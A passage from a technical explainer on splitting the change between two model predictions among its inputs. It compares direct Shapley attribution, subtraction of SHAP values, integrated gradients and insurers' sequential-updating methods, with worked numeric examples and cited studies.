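The step from 90% to 96% is small in percentage points but large in log-odds, so A's contribution is negative on the probability scale and positive on the log-odds scale. A's Shapley value for the probability is −2 points, but rescaling the log-odds contributions to sum to the 46-point rise gives A about +4.2 points. Both sets of contributions have the right total. The safest choice is to compute the contributions directly on the scale the user will see.

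Combining contributions can also put them on the wrong scale. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* explains warnings from a model that derives many inputs from each of a patient's signals. The paper adds up the contributions of each signal's inputs to get one number per signal, because averaging them would break efficiency.

### Why the total cannot check the split

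The predictions on hybrid inputs cancel in the proof of efficiency, so errors in them cancel too. Suppose a software fault made the patient model return 90 instead of 25 for the hybrid input (3, 1, 2). If heart rate switched first, its contribution would be 90 − 19 = 71 and lactate's would be 31 − 90 = −59. If lactate switched first, the contributions would still be 8 for heart rate and 4 for lactate. The averages, 39.5 for heart rate and −27.5 for lactate, would be absurd, but they would still sum to 12, the actual change in the prediction. The same would happen if the model worked as designed but predicted badly for (3, 1, 2) because its training data included no similar patient.

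Two good models can also split the same change differently. If two laboratories measure the same substance and always agree, one model may rely on the first laboratory's result and another on the second's. Both models make identical predictions, but the explanation for one attributes the whole change to the first result and the explanation for the other attributes it to the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. Here "complete" describes the ranking, so the theorem isn't about contributions that sum to Δ.

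The contributions also don't show whether the prediction became more accurate. A rise in predicted sepsis risk from 10% to 40% has the same contributions whether or not the patient turns out to have sepsis. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe (2023) consider an engineer who wants to know why a building's energy use differs from the model's forecast. They show that Shapley values and integrated gradients are the wrong tools for this because they explain how the prediction moves away from a reference, regardless of the true value. If the true value y is a fixed number, explaining F − y instead of F doesn't help, since y cancels from every difference.

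### A theorem against complete attributions

Some researchers have gone further and argued against efficiency itself. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at telling a user how a model behaves. The theorem has four main premises:

- The method is complete, which is another name for efficient: its contributions sum to the prediction minus the reference prediction, or minus an average over several references.
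- The method is linear, so that it explains a sum of functions by adding up its explanations of each.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The question is about the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input. If the reference is a single example, it lies outside that neighbourhood.

SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy the first two premises. Under these premises, no procedure that uses the contributions to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a slightly higher heart rate would raise the risk, is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. In the worst case over the possible models, the procedure's sensitivity (the probability that it answers yes when the truth is yes) and specificity (the probability that it answers no when the truth is no) sum to at most 1, the same total a coin toss achieves.

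A model with one input is enough to see why. Suppose the input rises from 0 to 1 and the predicted risk rises from 10% to 40%. In model A, the risk rises steadily and would continue to rise beyond 1. In model B, it reaches 50% at 0.9 and then falls, reaching 40% at 1 and continuing down. By completeness, the input's contribution is +30 percentage points in both models, but a slightly higher input would raise the risk in A and lower it in B. A reader who sees only this contribution and answers "raise" with probability p is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, so these probabilities always sum to 1. With more inputs, linearity allows a similar construction for each of them.

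Bilodeau and colleagues apply this result to rule out several popular uses of attributions: describing a model's local behaviour, finding inputs the model should not be using, and advising people how to get a better outcome, such as a loan. They recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs, which can work better than more complicated attribution methods.

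The theorem is a worst-case result. If the analyst knows that the model is linear, dividing a feature's contribution by the change in that feature gives the slope exactly. The theorem applies because a neural network could behave quite differently between and around the two inputs, and the contributions alone cannot rule this out.

When the reference is the earlier input, whether the theorem applies depends on the question. Suppose a patient's heart rate rose from 80 to 110 and contributed +7 points. A doctor who asks whether the risk would fall if the heart rate came down to 105 is asking about a small neighbourhood of the later input. The earlier input is outside that neighbourhood, so the theorem applies and the +7 may be misleading. The problem is even clearer for inputs that did not change, such as glucose. Glucose gets 0 under every model, so its contribution does not show how the model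 responds to it. In the patient example, each further unit would add 4 points.

If only the heart rate had changed between the two predictions, its contribution would equal the amount by which the risk would fall if the heart rate returned to 80. When other inputs have changed too, the Shapley value averages this effect over several hybrid inputs. A doctor who wants the effect of reversing only the heart rate can run the model once more with the heart rate set back to 80 and the other inputs left at their new values. In the patient example, this lowers the risk by 8 points, while the Shapley value for heart rate is 7 points.

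Giving up efficiency wouldn't avoid the problem. When there is only one input, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, the effect of switching the input alone and the effect of undoing it alone are all +30 for both models above. The problem arises from using a comparison of two predictions to answer a question about a third. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to use contributions to predict what a further change would do, but not a reason to replace Shapley values with one of these other rules.

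### Changing the weights to improve the ranking

In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) propose dropping efficiency for a different reason. The Shapley value takes a player's average effect on coalitions of each size, then averages the results with equal weight on every size. WeightedSHAP learns the weights from data instead. The resulting rules, which game theorists call semivalues, satisfy all of Shapley's axioms except efficiency.

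The patient example shows why efficiency requires equal weights. Let w be the weight on switching first and 1 − w the weight on switching second. Heart rate gets 6w + 8(1 − w) and lactate gets 4w + 6(1 − w), for a total of 14 − 4w. This equals 12 only if w = 1/2.

Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency isn't essential because users often want to know only which inputs matter most. Doubling every contribution would break efficiency but leave the ranking unchanged, so a ranking doesn't need contributions that add up to the right total. To show that different weights give a better ranking, they also need a test of what "better" means.

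The test reveals the inputs one at a time, in descending order of absolute contribution. After each step, it measures the gap between the actual prediction and the average prediction for cases that match the revealed inputs. If the ranking is good, this gap shrinks quickly.

In one of their settings, the model is 1.5a + b, and the inputs a and b have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If a = 1 and b = −2, the prediction is −0.5. The Shapley values are 2.7 for a and −3.2 for b, so b ranks first in absolute value. But knowing only a would lead someone to expect a prediction of 2.1, an error of 2.6, while knowing only b would lead them to expect −3.8, an error of 3.3. By this test, a should rank first. Whether the Shapley ranking is wrong is debatable, since the two inputs move the prediction in opposite directions and neither alone gives a good idea of it.

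With 100 inputs, every pair of which had a correlation of 0.6, the errors summed over all the steps were 1.65 for Shapley values, 1.49 for undoing one input alone and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. Undoing one input alone did well in theory, but its values were the hardest to estimate accurately, so Kwon and Zou preferred a mixture.

Kwon and Zou then tried 13 sets of weights on four regression and four classification datasets. They chose the weights that minimised the test error. The equal weights of the Shapley value were among the candidates, so WeightedSHAP could not do worse than the Shapley value on that measure. Its results on other measures are better evidence. On a fraud dataset, its 14 highest-ranked inputs were enough to reach an AUC of 0.995. AUC measures how well predictions separate fraud from normal cases, and 1 is perfect. The Shapley ranking always scored lower. They acknowledge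 that researchers have no agreed measure of a good attribution and that users with different purposes may need different weights.

All of these experiments explained single predictions relative to an average and filled in absent inputs from matching cases. An analyst could use the same weights with the earlier input as the reference, but the experiments don't show whether this would rank the causes of a change better.

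If the weights are chosen for the best ranking, multiplying every contribution by a constant can restore the total, but this breaks additivity because the constant depends on the game. For F = xyz, the Banzhaf values sum to 3/4, so the constant is 4/3 and each input gets 1/3. Now add a term to make F = xyz + x, with the same move from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The Banzhaf values are 5/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to 7/4, while Δ is 2. The constant is now 8/7, and x gets 10/7. Additivity would require x to get 4/3, which is 1/3 from the product plus 1 from the added term. If the unscaled values sum to 0 and Δ is not 0, no constant can restore the total.

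### The case for totals that reconcile

Many users need an attribution mainly to account for the total change. Zhou and colleagues consider an attribution trustworthy only if its contributions add up exactly to the change. Mei and Lin, writing about bank forecasts, also want an attribution that reconciles with the total. A risk manager who has to explain a $40 million rise in expected losses would have little use for a list of causes that added up to $30 million or $120 million, even if it ranked them perfectly.

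Efficiency also makes each number meaningful without comparison to other cases. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings*, a paper on explaining optimisation problems, makes this point about integrated gradients, which have the same property under the name completeness. A contribution of 7 is 7 units of the change in the output, whereas a score from a method without a fixed total may be meaningful only when compared with other scores. The paper adds that once the total is right, the important question is how the method divides it.

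Because the contributions sum to Δ, users can also add them into subtotals. Zhou and colleagues arrange theirs in a table with a row for each data centre and a column for each quantity used to calculate the success rate, such as the number of successful requests. The row totals show which centre was responsible for the change, the column totals show which quantity was, and both sets of totals sum to Δ. However, a subtotal can differ from the Shapley value that the group would get as a single player, as the merged inputs in the product example showed.

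These are good reasons to require efficiency when the purpose is to account for a change, but weaker ones when it is only to find the most important inputs. Changing the inputs one at a time in a single fixed order also gives contributions that add up to the total change, and it needs far fewer runs of the model. Mei and Lin's case for the Shapley value therefore depends on avoiding an arbitrary order.

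## Explaining the change directly or subtracting two explanations

The direct method uses the earlier input as the reference, so it requires a new calculation for every pair of predictions. Many monitoring systems already compute SHAP values for each prediction against one fixed reference, such as a dataset of typical patients, so a common shortcut is to subtract the earlier SHAP values from the later ones.

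These differences also sum to Δ. Let r be the reference, and let φᵢ(x) be the SHAP value of input i when the model receives x. By efficiency,

Σᵢ φᵢ(later input) = F(later input) − F(r)

Σᵢ φᵢ(earlier input) = F(earlier input) − F(r)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels F(r) and leaves Δ. If the reference is a dataset, the average prediction over it replaces F(r) and also cancels.

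For the patient whose risk rose from 19 to 31, patients A and B from the earlier comparison can serve as the dataset. Their average risk was 17.

| Prediction explained | h | l | g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later (31) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 14 |
| Earlier (19) | −3.5 | −2.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Difference | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |

The direct method also gave 7, 5 and 0. The results match exactly because A happened to have the patient's earlier heart rate and lactate, and B had the later ones. With a reference of zero for every input, subtracting the two explanations gives 6.5, 5.5 and 0, which still sum to 12.

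The differences between the two sets of SHAP values sum to the change in the prediction only if both sets use the same reference. If the hospital updated its dataset between the two predictions and the average risk in it rose from 17 to 20, the later SHAP values would sum to 11 and the differences to 9, although the prediction rose by 12.

Subtraction takes less computation when people want to compare many pairs of times. A day of 24 hourly predictions has 276 pairs. Subtraction covers them all with 24 explanations, while the direct method needs 276.

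### The Delta-XAI wrapper

In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues work out when other explanation methods allow this shortcut. They define a function, which they call a wrapper, that takes the inputs from both times and returns the difference between the predictions:

g(earlier input, later input) = F(later input) − F(earlier input)

Any method that explains a single prediction can then explain g, but in general it needs a new calculation for each pair of times. If the method is linear, its explanation of the difference between two functions equals the difference between their explanations. Explaining g then gives the same result as explaining the two predictions separately and subtracting. If the method is also complete (efficient) and uses a fixed reference, the contributions sum to Δ. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both linear and complete.

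The models in *Delta-XAI* read a window of recent measurements, and the windows for two nearby predictions overlap. Subtracting one explanation from the other therefore splits Δ into three parts: the contributions of measurements that have entered the window, minus those of measurements that have left it, plus the changes in the contributions of measurements that are in both windows. Kim and colleagues call the last part a delayed effect. These measurements have not changed, but the model now combines them with newer ones.

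Subtraction can fail badly for a method that isn't linear, such as Dynamask, which learns a mask that picks out the important measurements. Kim and colleagues removed the 50 highest-ranked measurements one after another and added up the resulting changes in g. The total was about 80 times larger when Dynamask explained g directly than when they subtracted two separate Dynamask explanations.

With GradSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from the model's gradients, the wrapper gave the two predictions different references, so the contributions no longer summed to Δ. Kim and colleagues instead ran GradSHAP once for each prediction with a shared reference and subtracted the results.

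The wrapper explains the difference between two predictions by comparing both the earlier and the later input with a third input, the reference. This differs from the direct method, which compares the two inputs with each other.

### Credit for an input that did not move

Suppose a share trades at x euros and the exchange rate is y dollars per euro, so its value in dollars is F = xy. The price rises from 1 to 3 euros while the exchange rate stays at 2. The value rises from 2 to 6 dollars, so the change is Δ = 4.

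The direct method attributes the whole 4-dollar rise to the price. If subtraction uses (0, 0) as the reference, the whole value is an interaction between price and exchange rate, which the Shapley value splits equally. The price and the exchange rate each get 1 of the earlier 2 dollars and 3 of the later 6. The differences are (2, 2), so the exchange rate gets half of the rise even though it did not change.

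The split depends on the reference exchange rate but not on the reference price. If the reference exchange rate is b, subtracting the two explanations attributes 2 + b to the price and 2 − b to the exchange rate.

| Reference exchange rate | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | −3 |

The two methods agree only when b = 2, the actual exchange rate. In general, subtraction always gives an unchanged input zero if the reference has the same value for that input, or if the input doesn't interact with any that changed. Glucose got zero in the patient example for the second reason. The direct method is a special case of subtraction that uses the earlier inputs as the reference. The earlier SHAP values are then all zero, so subtracting them leaves the later ones unchanged.

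The exchange rate's contribution is meaningful because it reflects how the value of the price rise compares with its value at the reference rate. At a reference rate of 1, the rise of 2 euros would have been worth 2 dollars, but at the actual rate it was worth 4. Subtraction divides the extra 2 dollars equally between the price and the exchange rate, so the price contributes 3 dollars and the exchange rate 1.

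The better answer depends on who is asking. Suppose a patient with chronic kidney disease catches an infection, and the predicted risk jumps. A nurse starting a shift wants to know what is new, which is the infection. A doctor may wonder why the infection raised the risk so much more than in other patients. The doctor needs to know about the kidney disease, which the direct method leaves out. Subtraction would include it if most of the reference patients have healthy kidneys. The direct method is the better default for explaining a change because its answer doesn't depend on a third input that the person asking may never have seen.

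### A tool for wind turbine engineers

In *Why did the prediction change?*, an MIT master's thesis, Wang (2024) built a tool that subtracts SHAP values. It explains models that use 318 inputs derived from a wind turbine's records to predict whether its brake pads will fail. An engineer picks a turbine and two dates, and the tool lists the inputs with their old values, new values and changes in SHAP value.

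For one turbine, the predicted probability of failure fell from 17.3% on 10 January 2020 to 11.8% on 30 January. These inputs had the largest changes in contribution:

| Input | 10 January | 30 January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hydraulic pressure | −0.259 | 0.043 | +0.302 |
| Power lost in stoppages | 0.035 | −0.230 | −0.265 |
| Vibration | −0.189 | 0.063 | +0.252 |

The tool labels positive contributions as risk, so two of the three largest changes were towards failure. The three add up to +0.289, but the predicted risk fell, so many smaller changes must have outweighed them. A short list of the largest contributions can mislead in this way under the direct method too, so it should include the sum of the rest.

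Wang suggests that a case may be worth investigating if an input's contribution changes a lot while its value and the prediction barely change. Only subtraction can reveal such cases, since the direct method always assigns zero contribution to an unchanged input. However, the exchange rate example shows that such a change can occur because another input changed, so it isn't evidence of a fault in the model.

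The tool also displays SHAP values from models that predict different numbers of days ahead. Subtracting one model's values from another's would generally not give contributions that sum to the difference between their predictions, because each model has its own reference prediction and the two don't cancel. It is not yet clear whether any of this helps engineers, since Wang says the tool has not had a thorough case study with its users.

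### Steps that do not add up

The direct method also has a problem, because its contributions for successive steps may not add up to its contributions for the whole change. Suppose the share price and the exchange rate both start at 1. The price rises to 3, and later the exchange rate also rises to 3, so the input moves from (1, 1) through (3, 1) to (3, 3). The first step raises the value by 2 dollars, all due to the price. The second raises it by 6 dollars, all due to the exchange rate. The contributions over the two steps add up to (2, 6), but comparing only the start with the end gives (4, 4).

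Budhathoki and colleagues describe this as a paradox that arises when an analyst collapses several changes into one. Their version has three time points, and its two players are a single input and the model. They show that a player's contributions to two consecutive changes need not sum to its contribution to the whole change. The share example fits their version if we treat the exchange rate as a model that converts euros into dollars, and it gives the same numbers.

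They attribute this to the collapsed calculation leaving out the hybrid inputs that involve the middle time point. In the share example, the calculation also averages over two paths, one through (3, 1), which occurred, and one through (1, 3), which never did. The contributions therefore depend on how often the model runs. A system that recorded only the start and the end would report (4, 4), while one that also recorded the middle and added up the steps would report (2, 6).

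The discrepancy can persist even when nothing has changed overall. Suppose the price falls back to 1 while the exchange rate is still 3, and then the exchange rate also falls back to 1.

| Step | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to (3, 1) | +2 | 0 |
| (3, 1) to (3, 3) | 0 | +6 |
| (3, 3) to (1, 3) | −6 | 0 |
| (1, 3) to (1, 1) | 0 | −2 |
| Total | −4 | +4 |

The share is worth 1 dollar again, but the two inputs' contributions total −4 and +4. Each total would have been zero if the inputs had returned by the same route. The totals make sense as a history, because the price rose when euros were cheap and fell when they were expensive. But they are wrong as a comparison of the end with the start, since nothing differs between the two.

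Subtraction avoids this problem because the SHAP values at the middle time point cancel, so the contributions to consecutive changes always sum to the contributions to the whole change. With (0, 0) as the reference, the contributions are (1, 1) for the first step and (3, 3) for the second, which sum to (4, 4), the same as for the collapsed change. But in both steps, subtraction attributes half of the change in the prediction to an input that stayed the same.

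### Why no rule has all three properties

The direct method isn't additive over time, and subtraction can give a nonzero attribution to an input that didn't change. A rule that uses only the model and the two endpoints can avoid both problems while satisfying efficiency only if the model has no interactions between inputs.

To derive this, let Cᵢ(a → b) be the contribution the rule gives to input i when the inputs change from a to b. Assume that the three properties hold for every change.

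1. Pick any input r and define gᵢ(x) = Cᵢ(r → x). Additivity over time means that Cᵢ(r → a) + Cᵢ(a → b) = Cᵢ(r → b), so Cᵢ(a → b) = gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a). The rule is therefore a subtraction of two explanations with r as the reference.
2. Suppose a and b have the same value for input i. Then Cᵢ(a → b) = 0, so gᵢ(a) = gᵢ(b). This means that gᵢ depends only on the value of input i, and we can write it as fᵢ(xᵢ).
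3. By efficiency, F(x) − F(r) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ).

The model is therefore a constant plus a sum of single-input functions. For such a model, the rule Cᵢ(a → b) = fᵢ(bᵢ) − fᵢ(aᵢ) has all three properties, and the direct method and subtraction both reduce to it.

In the share's round trip, each step changes only one input, so efficiency and zero attribution for unchanged inputs require the rule to attribute the step's whole change in F to that input. The price's attributions then sum to −4, but additivity over time requires them to sum to 0 because the trip ends where it began. The size of this discrepancy, 4, is the interaction between the two inputs: F(3, 3) − F(3, 1) − F(1, 3) + F(1, 1) = 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4.

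The proof doesn't use symmetry, averaging over orders or hybrid inputs, so weighting the walks differently would not help. Nor would a method that avoids unrealistic hybrids but still looks only at the endpoints. At least one requirement has to be dropped, and the options for the share's move from (1, 1) through (3, 1) to (3, 3) are as follows.

| Method | Sum of the two steps | Whole change at once | What it gives up |
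|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (2, 6) | (4, 4) | Additivity over time |
| Subtraction, reference (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | Zero for unchanged inputs |
| Move one input, hold the other at 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | Efficiency |
| Always add up the recorded steps | (2, 6) | (2, 6) | Using only the endpoints |

Giving up additivity over time matters little when explaining a single change, since nobody will add its contributions to those of another. It matters more in a report that shows both hourly and daily contributions, because readers will expect the hourly contributions to sum to the daily ones.

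### How insurers explain profits and losses

Insurers face the same choice when they explain a year's profit or loss by changes in risk factors such as interest rates and exchange rates, as European regulation requires. *Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations* (2022) describes two common methods. Sequential updating changes the factors cumulatively in a chosen order, and the one-at-a-time method changes each factor alone.

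Flaig and Junike (2023), in *Profit and loss attribution*, compared these methods on financial market data from 2003 to 2022. The one-at-a-time method could leave a significant part of the profit or loss unexplained, and the results of sequential updating depended significantly on the order of the updates. They recommend averaging over all orders, which is the direct Shapley method. This works well for one annual report, but twelve monthly reports made this way may not add up to the annual one.

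Christiansen (2021), in *On the decomposition of an insurer's profits and losses*, comes to a different recommendation. He treats each factor's contribution as a running total, so contributions to successive periods add up automatically. He then requires three things:

- Additivity: the contributions sum to the whole profit or loss. This is efficiency under another name.
- Normalization: a factor's running total stays constant while the factor does.
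- Stability: small delays or gaps in the recorded data make little difference to the result.

These requirements lead to sequential updating over ever shorter intervals, provided that the results converge. Christiansen calls this infinitesimal sequential updating. It is consistent with the impossibility result above because it uses the full history of the risk factors, not just the endpoints.

Shorter intervals can make the order of updates matter less. Suppose the share's price and the exchange rate rise together at a steady pace from 1 to 3, and the analyst always updates the price first. With a single interval, the price contributes 2 and the exchange rate 6. With ten intervals they contribute 3.8 and 4.2, and with a hundred they contribute 3.98 and 4.02. The contributions approach 4 each as the intervals get shorter. But if the whole rise in the price comes before the rise in the exchange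 rate, the contributions are 2 and 6 however short the intervals are.

Shorter intervals don't always remove the dependence on order, as *A General Surplus Decomposition Principle in Life Insurance* (2021) points out. If two factors jump at the same instant, no interval is short enough to separate them. Hospital data have this problem whenever several blood results arrive together. The analyst still has to choose an order for the simultaneous changes or average over the possible orders.

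### Time-consistent SHAP

Game theorists have also used differences between successive Shapley values, to keep partners in a long-running venture from leaving early. Each partner is promised a total at the start. The payments are timed so that, at every date, what a partner has received so far plus the partner's Shapley value in the rest of the venture equals the promised total. If φ(t, i) is the Shapley value of partner i in the part of the venture that remains at time t, the payment at time t must be

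β(t, i) = φ(t, i) − φ(t + 1, i)

Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, apply this schedule to models that read a window of past measurements. They first compute the contribution of each feature's whole history in the window. They then fix the oldest measurements at their actual values, compute the contribution of the rest of each history, and repeat this step by step towards the present. The differences between successive results give each time step's share of a feature's contribution.

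This takes much less computation than treating every measurement as a separate player. With N features and W time steps, there are W × 2ᴺ coalitions instead of 2ᵂᴺ. For five features and ten time steps, that is 320 instead of more than a quadrillion.

Time-consistent SHAP spreads the explanation of one prediction over the times in its window, rather than explaining a change between two predictions. It also has the same weakness as subtraction. Suppose a model multiplies the latest value of x by the previous value of y, both of which are 1, and the reference is 0 throughout. Before any time step is fixed, x and y get 1/2 each. Once the previous time step is fixed at its actual values, x gets 1 and y gets 0. The attribution to x for the previous time step is therefore 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, even if x was 0 at that time, the same as its reference value.

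Villani and colleagues tested the method on a neural network trained on household electricity data, with windows of ten time steps. They compared it with VARSHAP, their version of a standard SHAP approximation, which treats each feature at each time step as a separate player. The two methods gave very different results, and the predictions with the largest contributions under one were generally not those with the largest under the other. No correct answer was known, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

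### How doctors rated the approaches

The best evidence on what users find convincing comes from *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019), which did not use Shapley values. An intensive care doctor and two medical students judged explanations for 40 alerts, each reporting a sharp rise in a patient's predicted risk of dying in hospital. Each method picked three new test results, and the raters judged how far each result indicated that the patient had got worse.

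Three of the methods resemble the approaches in this section. One was a form of integrated gradients that used the patient's earlier results as the reference. Another measured how strongly a result was associated with death across all patients, then subtracted the same measure for the patient's earlier result. The third attributed the change in the prediction at each step to the single result that had just arrived, so its contributions were additive over time.

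| Method | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier results as the reference | 0.57 | 0.47–0.68 |
| Subtraction | 0.52 | 0.39–0.63 |
| Credit each step to the newest result | 0.40 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.16–0.33 |

The ranking favours using the earlier results as the reference, but the intervals for the first three methods overlap. The methods also differ in more than how they treat time, since the second uses statistics about other patients while the first and third use a neural network. Subtraction may have added little, because the same statistics also scored 0.52 without it. Hardt and colleagues say only a user study in a clinical setting can establish whether such explanations help doctors make decisions.

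One case shows why doctors may prefer a comparison with the patient's own earlier results. The predicted risk for a patient with suspected sepsis rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The subtraction method picked a high temperature, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The oxygen level had been 100% before, and the rater did not accept it as evidence that the patient had got worse. The method that used the earlier results as its reference picked low urine output and two blood pressure readings. The readings were only slightly low, but they had fallen from 72 to 55 and from 95 to 74. The raters found all three results convincing.

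## Following the inputs along a path

The Shapley calculation switches each input from its old value to its new one in a single step. Integrated gradients changes all the inputs together in small steps. It scored highest in the doctors' ratings with a patient's earlier results as the reference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to explain single predictions of neural networks relative to a neutral reference, such as a black image. To explain a change between two predictions, the analyst uses the earlier input as the reference instead.

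Let a be the earlier input and b the later one, and let x(t) = a + t(b − a) be the point a fraction t of the way along the straight line between them. The contribution of input i is

Cᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x(t)) dt

The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the prediction when only input i moves. The integral averages this slope along the line, and the formula multiplies the average by the change in input i.

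In the patient model, F = 5 + 2h + 3l + hl + 4g, the slope for heart rate is 2 + l. Lactate goes from 1 to 2 along the line, so this slope averages 3.5. Heart rate rose by 2, so it gets 7. The slope for lactate is 3 + h, which averages 5, and lactate rose by 1, so it gets 5. Glucose has a slope of 4 but did not change, so it gets 0. These are also the Shapley values.

The contributions sum to Δ because of the chain rule. As t increases, the prediction changes at the rate

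dF/dt = Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(b) − F(a), which is Δ, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the contributions.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at a limited number of points. One run of the standard gradient calculation gives the slopes for all the inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 runs. Mei and Lin recommend checking how far the sum of the approximate contributions is from Δ and adding points if the gap is too large.

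### Why a square changes the split

The Shapley value and integrated gradients give different attributions for F = xy² when the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Changing either input alone leaves the prediction at 0, so the whole change of 1 is an interaction and the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Integrated gradients follows the straight line between the two points, where x and y both equal t as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope for x is y² = t², which averages 1/3, and the slope for y is 2xy = 2t², which averages 2/3. Each input changes by 1, so these averages are the attributions.

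According to *Distributing Synergy Functions*, integrated gradients always divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, here 1 to 2. It treats xy² as three factors, two of which belong to y. The Shapley value uses only the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where y² and y are equal, so squaring y does not change the result. The two methods agree when no input appears with a power above 1, as in the patient model. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that they also agree when the model is a sum of smooth functions of single inputs.

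*Distributing Synergy Functions* regards the equal split as unsophisticated, and gives the example of x¹⁰⁰y, where both inputs rise from 0 to 2. The Shapley value divides the change equally, while integrated gradients gives x 100 times as much as y. The example is persuasive if the inputs rose gradually, but less so if a new blood result replaced an old one in a single update, because the model never ran on the values in between.

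Integrated gradients also depends on how the analyst encodes the inputs. If a laboratory reports z = y² instead of y, the same model becomes xz, and the split changes from (1/3, 2/3) to (1/2, 1/2). Squaring an input or taking its logarithm changes the split, but changing its units does not. The Shapley value is the same under every encoding because it uses only each input's old and new values.

Sundararajan and colleagues give another example in which the methods differ. The minimum of two inputs rises from 0 to 1 as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar move ending at (5, 1), but these are wrong.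 Switching either input alone leaves the minimum at 0, so each should get 1/2.

### The Aumann–Shapley rule

Integrated gradients applies a rule for sharing costs that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Suppose several customers share a facility whose cost depends on how much each one demands. The rule increases all the demands from zero in proportion and charges each customer, for each unit they demand, the average marginal cost of their demand along the way.

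Sundararajan and Najmi explain how this extends the ordinary Shapley value. They cut each input's change into m equal pieces, treat every piece as a separate player, and average over all the orders in which the pieces could switch. When m is large, about the same fraction of each input's pieces has switched at any point in a random order, so nearly all the walks stay close to the straight line.

For xy², the share of x works out as (2m + 1)/(6m):

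| Pieces per input | Share of x | Share of y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| 100 | 0.335 | 0.665 |

One piece per input gives the Shapley value, and the shares approach 1/3 and 2/3 as the number of pieces grows.

### Using the recorded history

The straight line is a convenient assumption about what happened between the two predictions. If a monitor recorded the inputs throughout, the analyst can integrate along the route they actually took. Let x(s) be the input at time s, and let xᵢ′(s) be the rate at which input i is changing. Its contribution between times s₁ and s₂ is

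Cᵢ = ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x(s)) × xᵢ′(s) ds, from s₁ to s₂

This rule has three useful properties:

- It is complete. By the chain rule, the terms inside the integrals sum to the rate of change of the prediction.
- It is additive over time. The integral over a day is the sum of the integrals over its hours.
- It gives zero to an input that never moved, because xᵢ′(s) is then 0 throughout.

No rule that uses only the endpoints can have all three for a model with interactions, as the previous section showed. Here the contributions depend on the route as well. For the share worth xy dollars, which moves from (1, 1) to (3, 3), three possible routes give these contributions:

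| Route | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises first | 2 | 6 |
| Both rise together | 4 | 4 |
| Exchange rate rises first | 6 | 2 |

If we plot price against exchange rate, the first and third routes enclose a square with an area of 4, which equals the difference between the price's contributions on the two routes. By Green's theorem, this difference equals the enclosed area for any smooth model of two inputs if we weight each part of the area by the strength of the interaction there. The route therefore makes no difference when the inputs don't interact.

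An input that changes and then returns to its starting value can get a nonzero contribution, as in the share's round trip. Suppose the patient's heart rate score rises from 1 to 3, then lactate rises from 1 to 2, and then heart rate returns to 1. Heart rate adds 6 points when it rises but removes 8 when it falls, because its effect is larger when lactate is high. Lactate adds 6. The risk rises from 19 to 23 overall, with contributions of −2 from heart rate and +6 from lactate. Comparing only the endpoints gives 0 for heart rate and +4 for lactate.

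The −2 is odd because this model's prediction never falls when heart rate rises, and heart rate did not end up lower. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) used paths that double back in this way to refute a claim in the original paper on integrated gradients. In that paper, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan cited a theorem about cost sharing to claim that only methods based on paths satisfy a certain list of axioms. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that shares are never negative, but predictions can fall and contributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is false if, as in the theorem, no input may double back along a path, and that adding an axiom makes it true. They say the same objection applies to Sundararajan and Najmi's later uniqueness result for integrated gradients.

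A monitor records readings at intervals, so the analyst must still assume a path between them. Joining successive readings with straight lines amounts to running integrated gradients on each step and adding up the results.

### Sequential updating at its limit

Insurers and banks reach a similar integral by applying sequential updating over ever shorter periods. *Sequential decompositions at their limit* (Junike, Stier and Christiansen, 2022), which also appeared as *Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations*, proves that the results converge if the portfolio's value is a sufficiently smooth function of the risk factors. When the factors move smoothly, the limit is the integral along their recorded history, whatever the order of updating.

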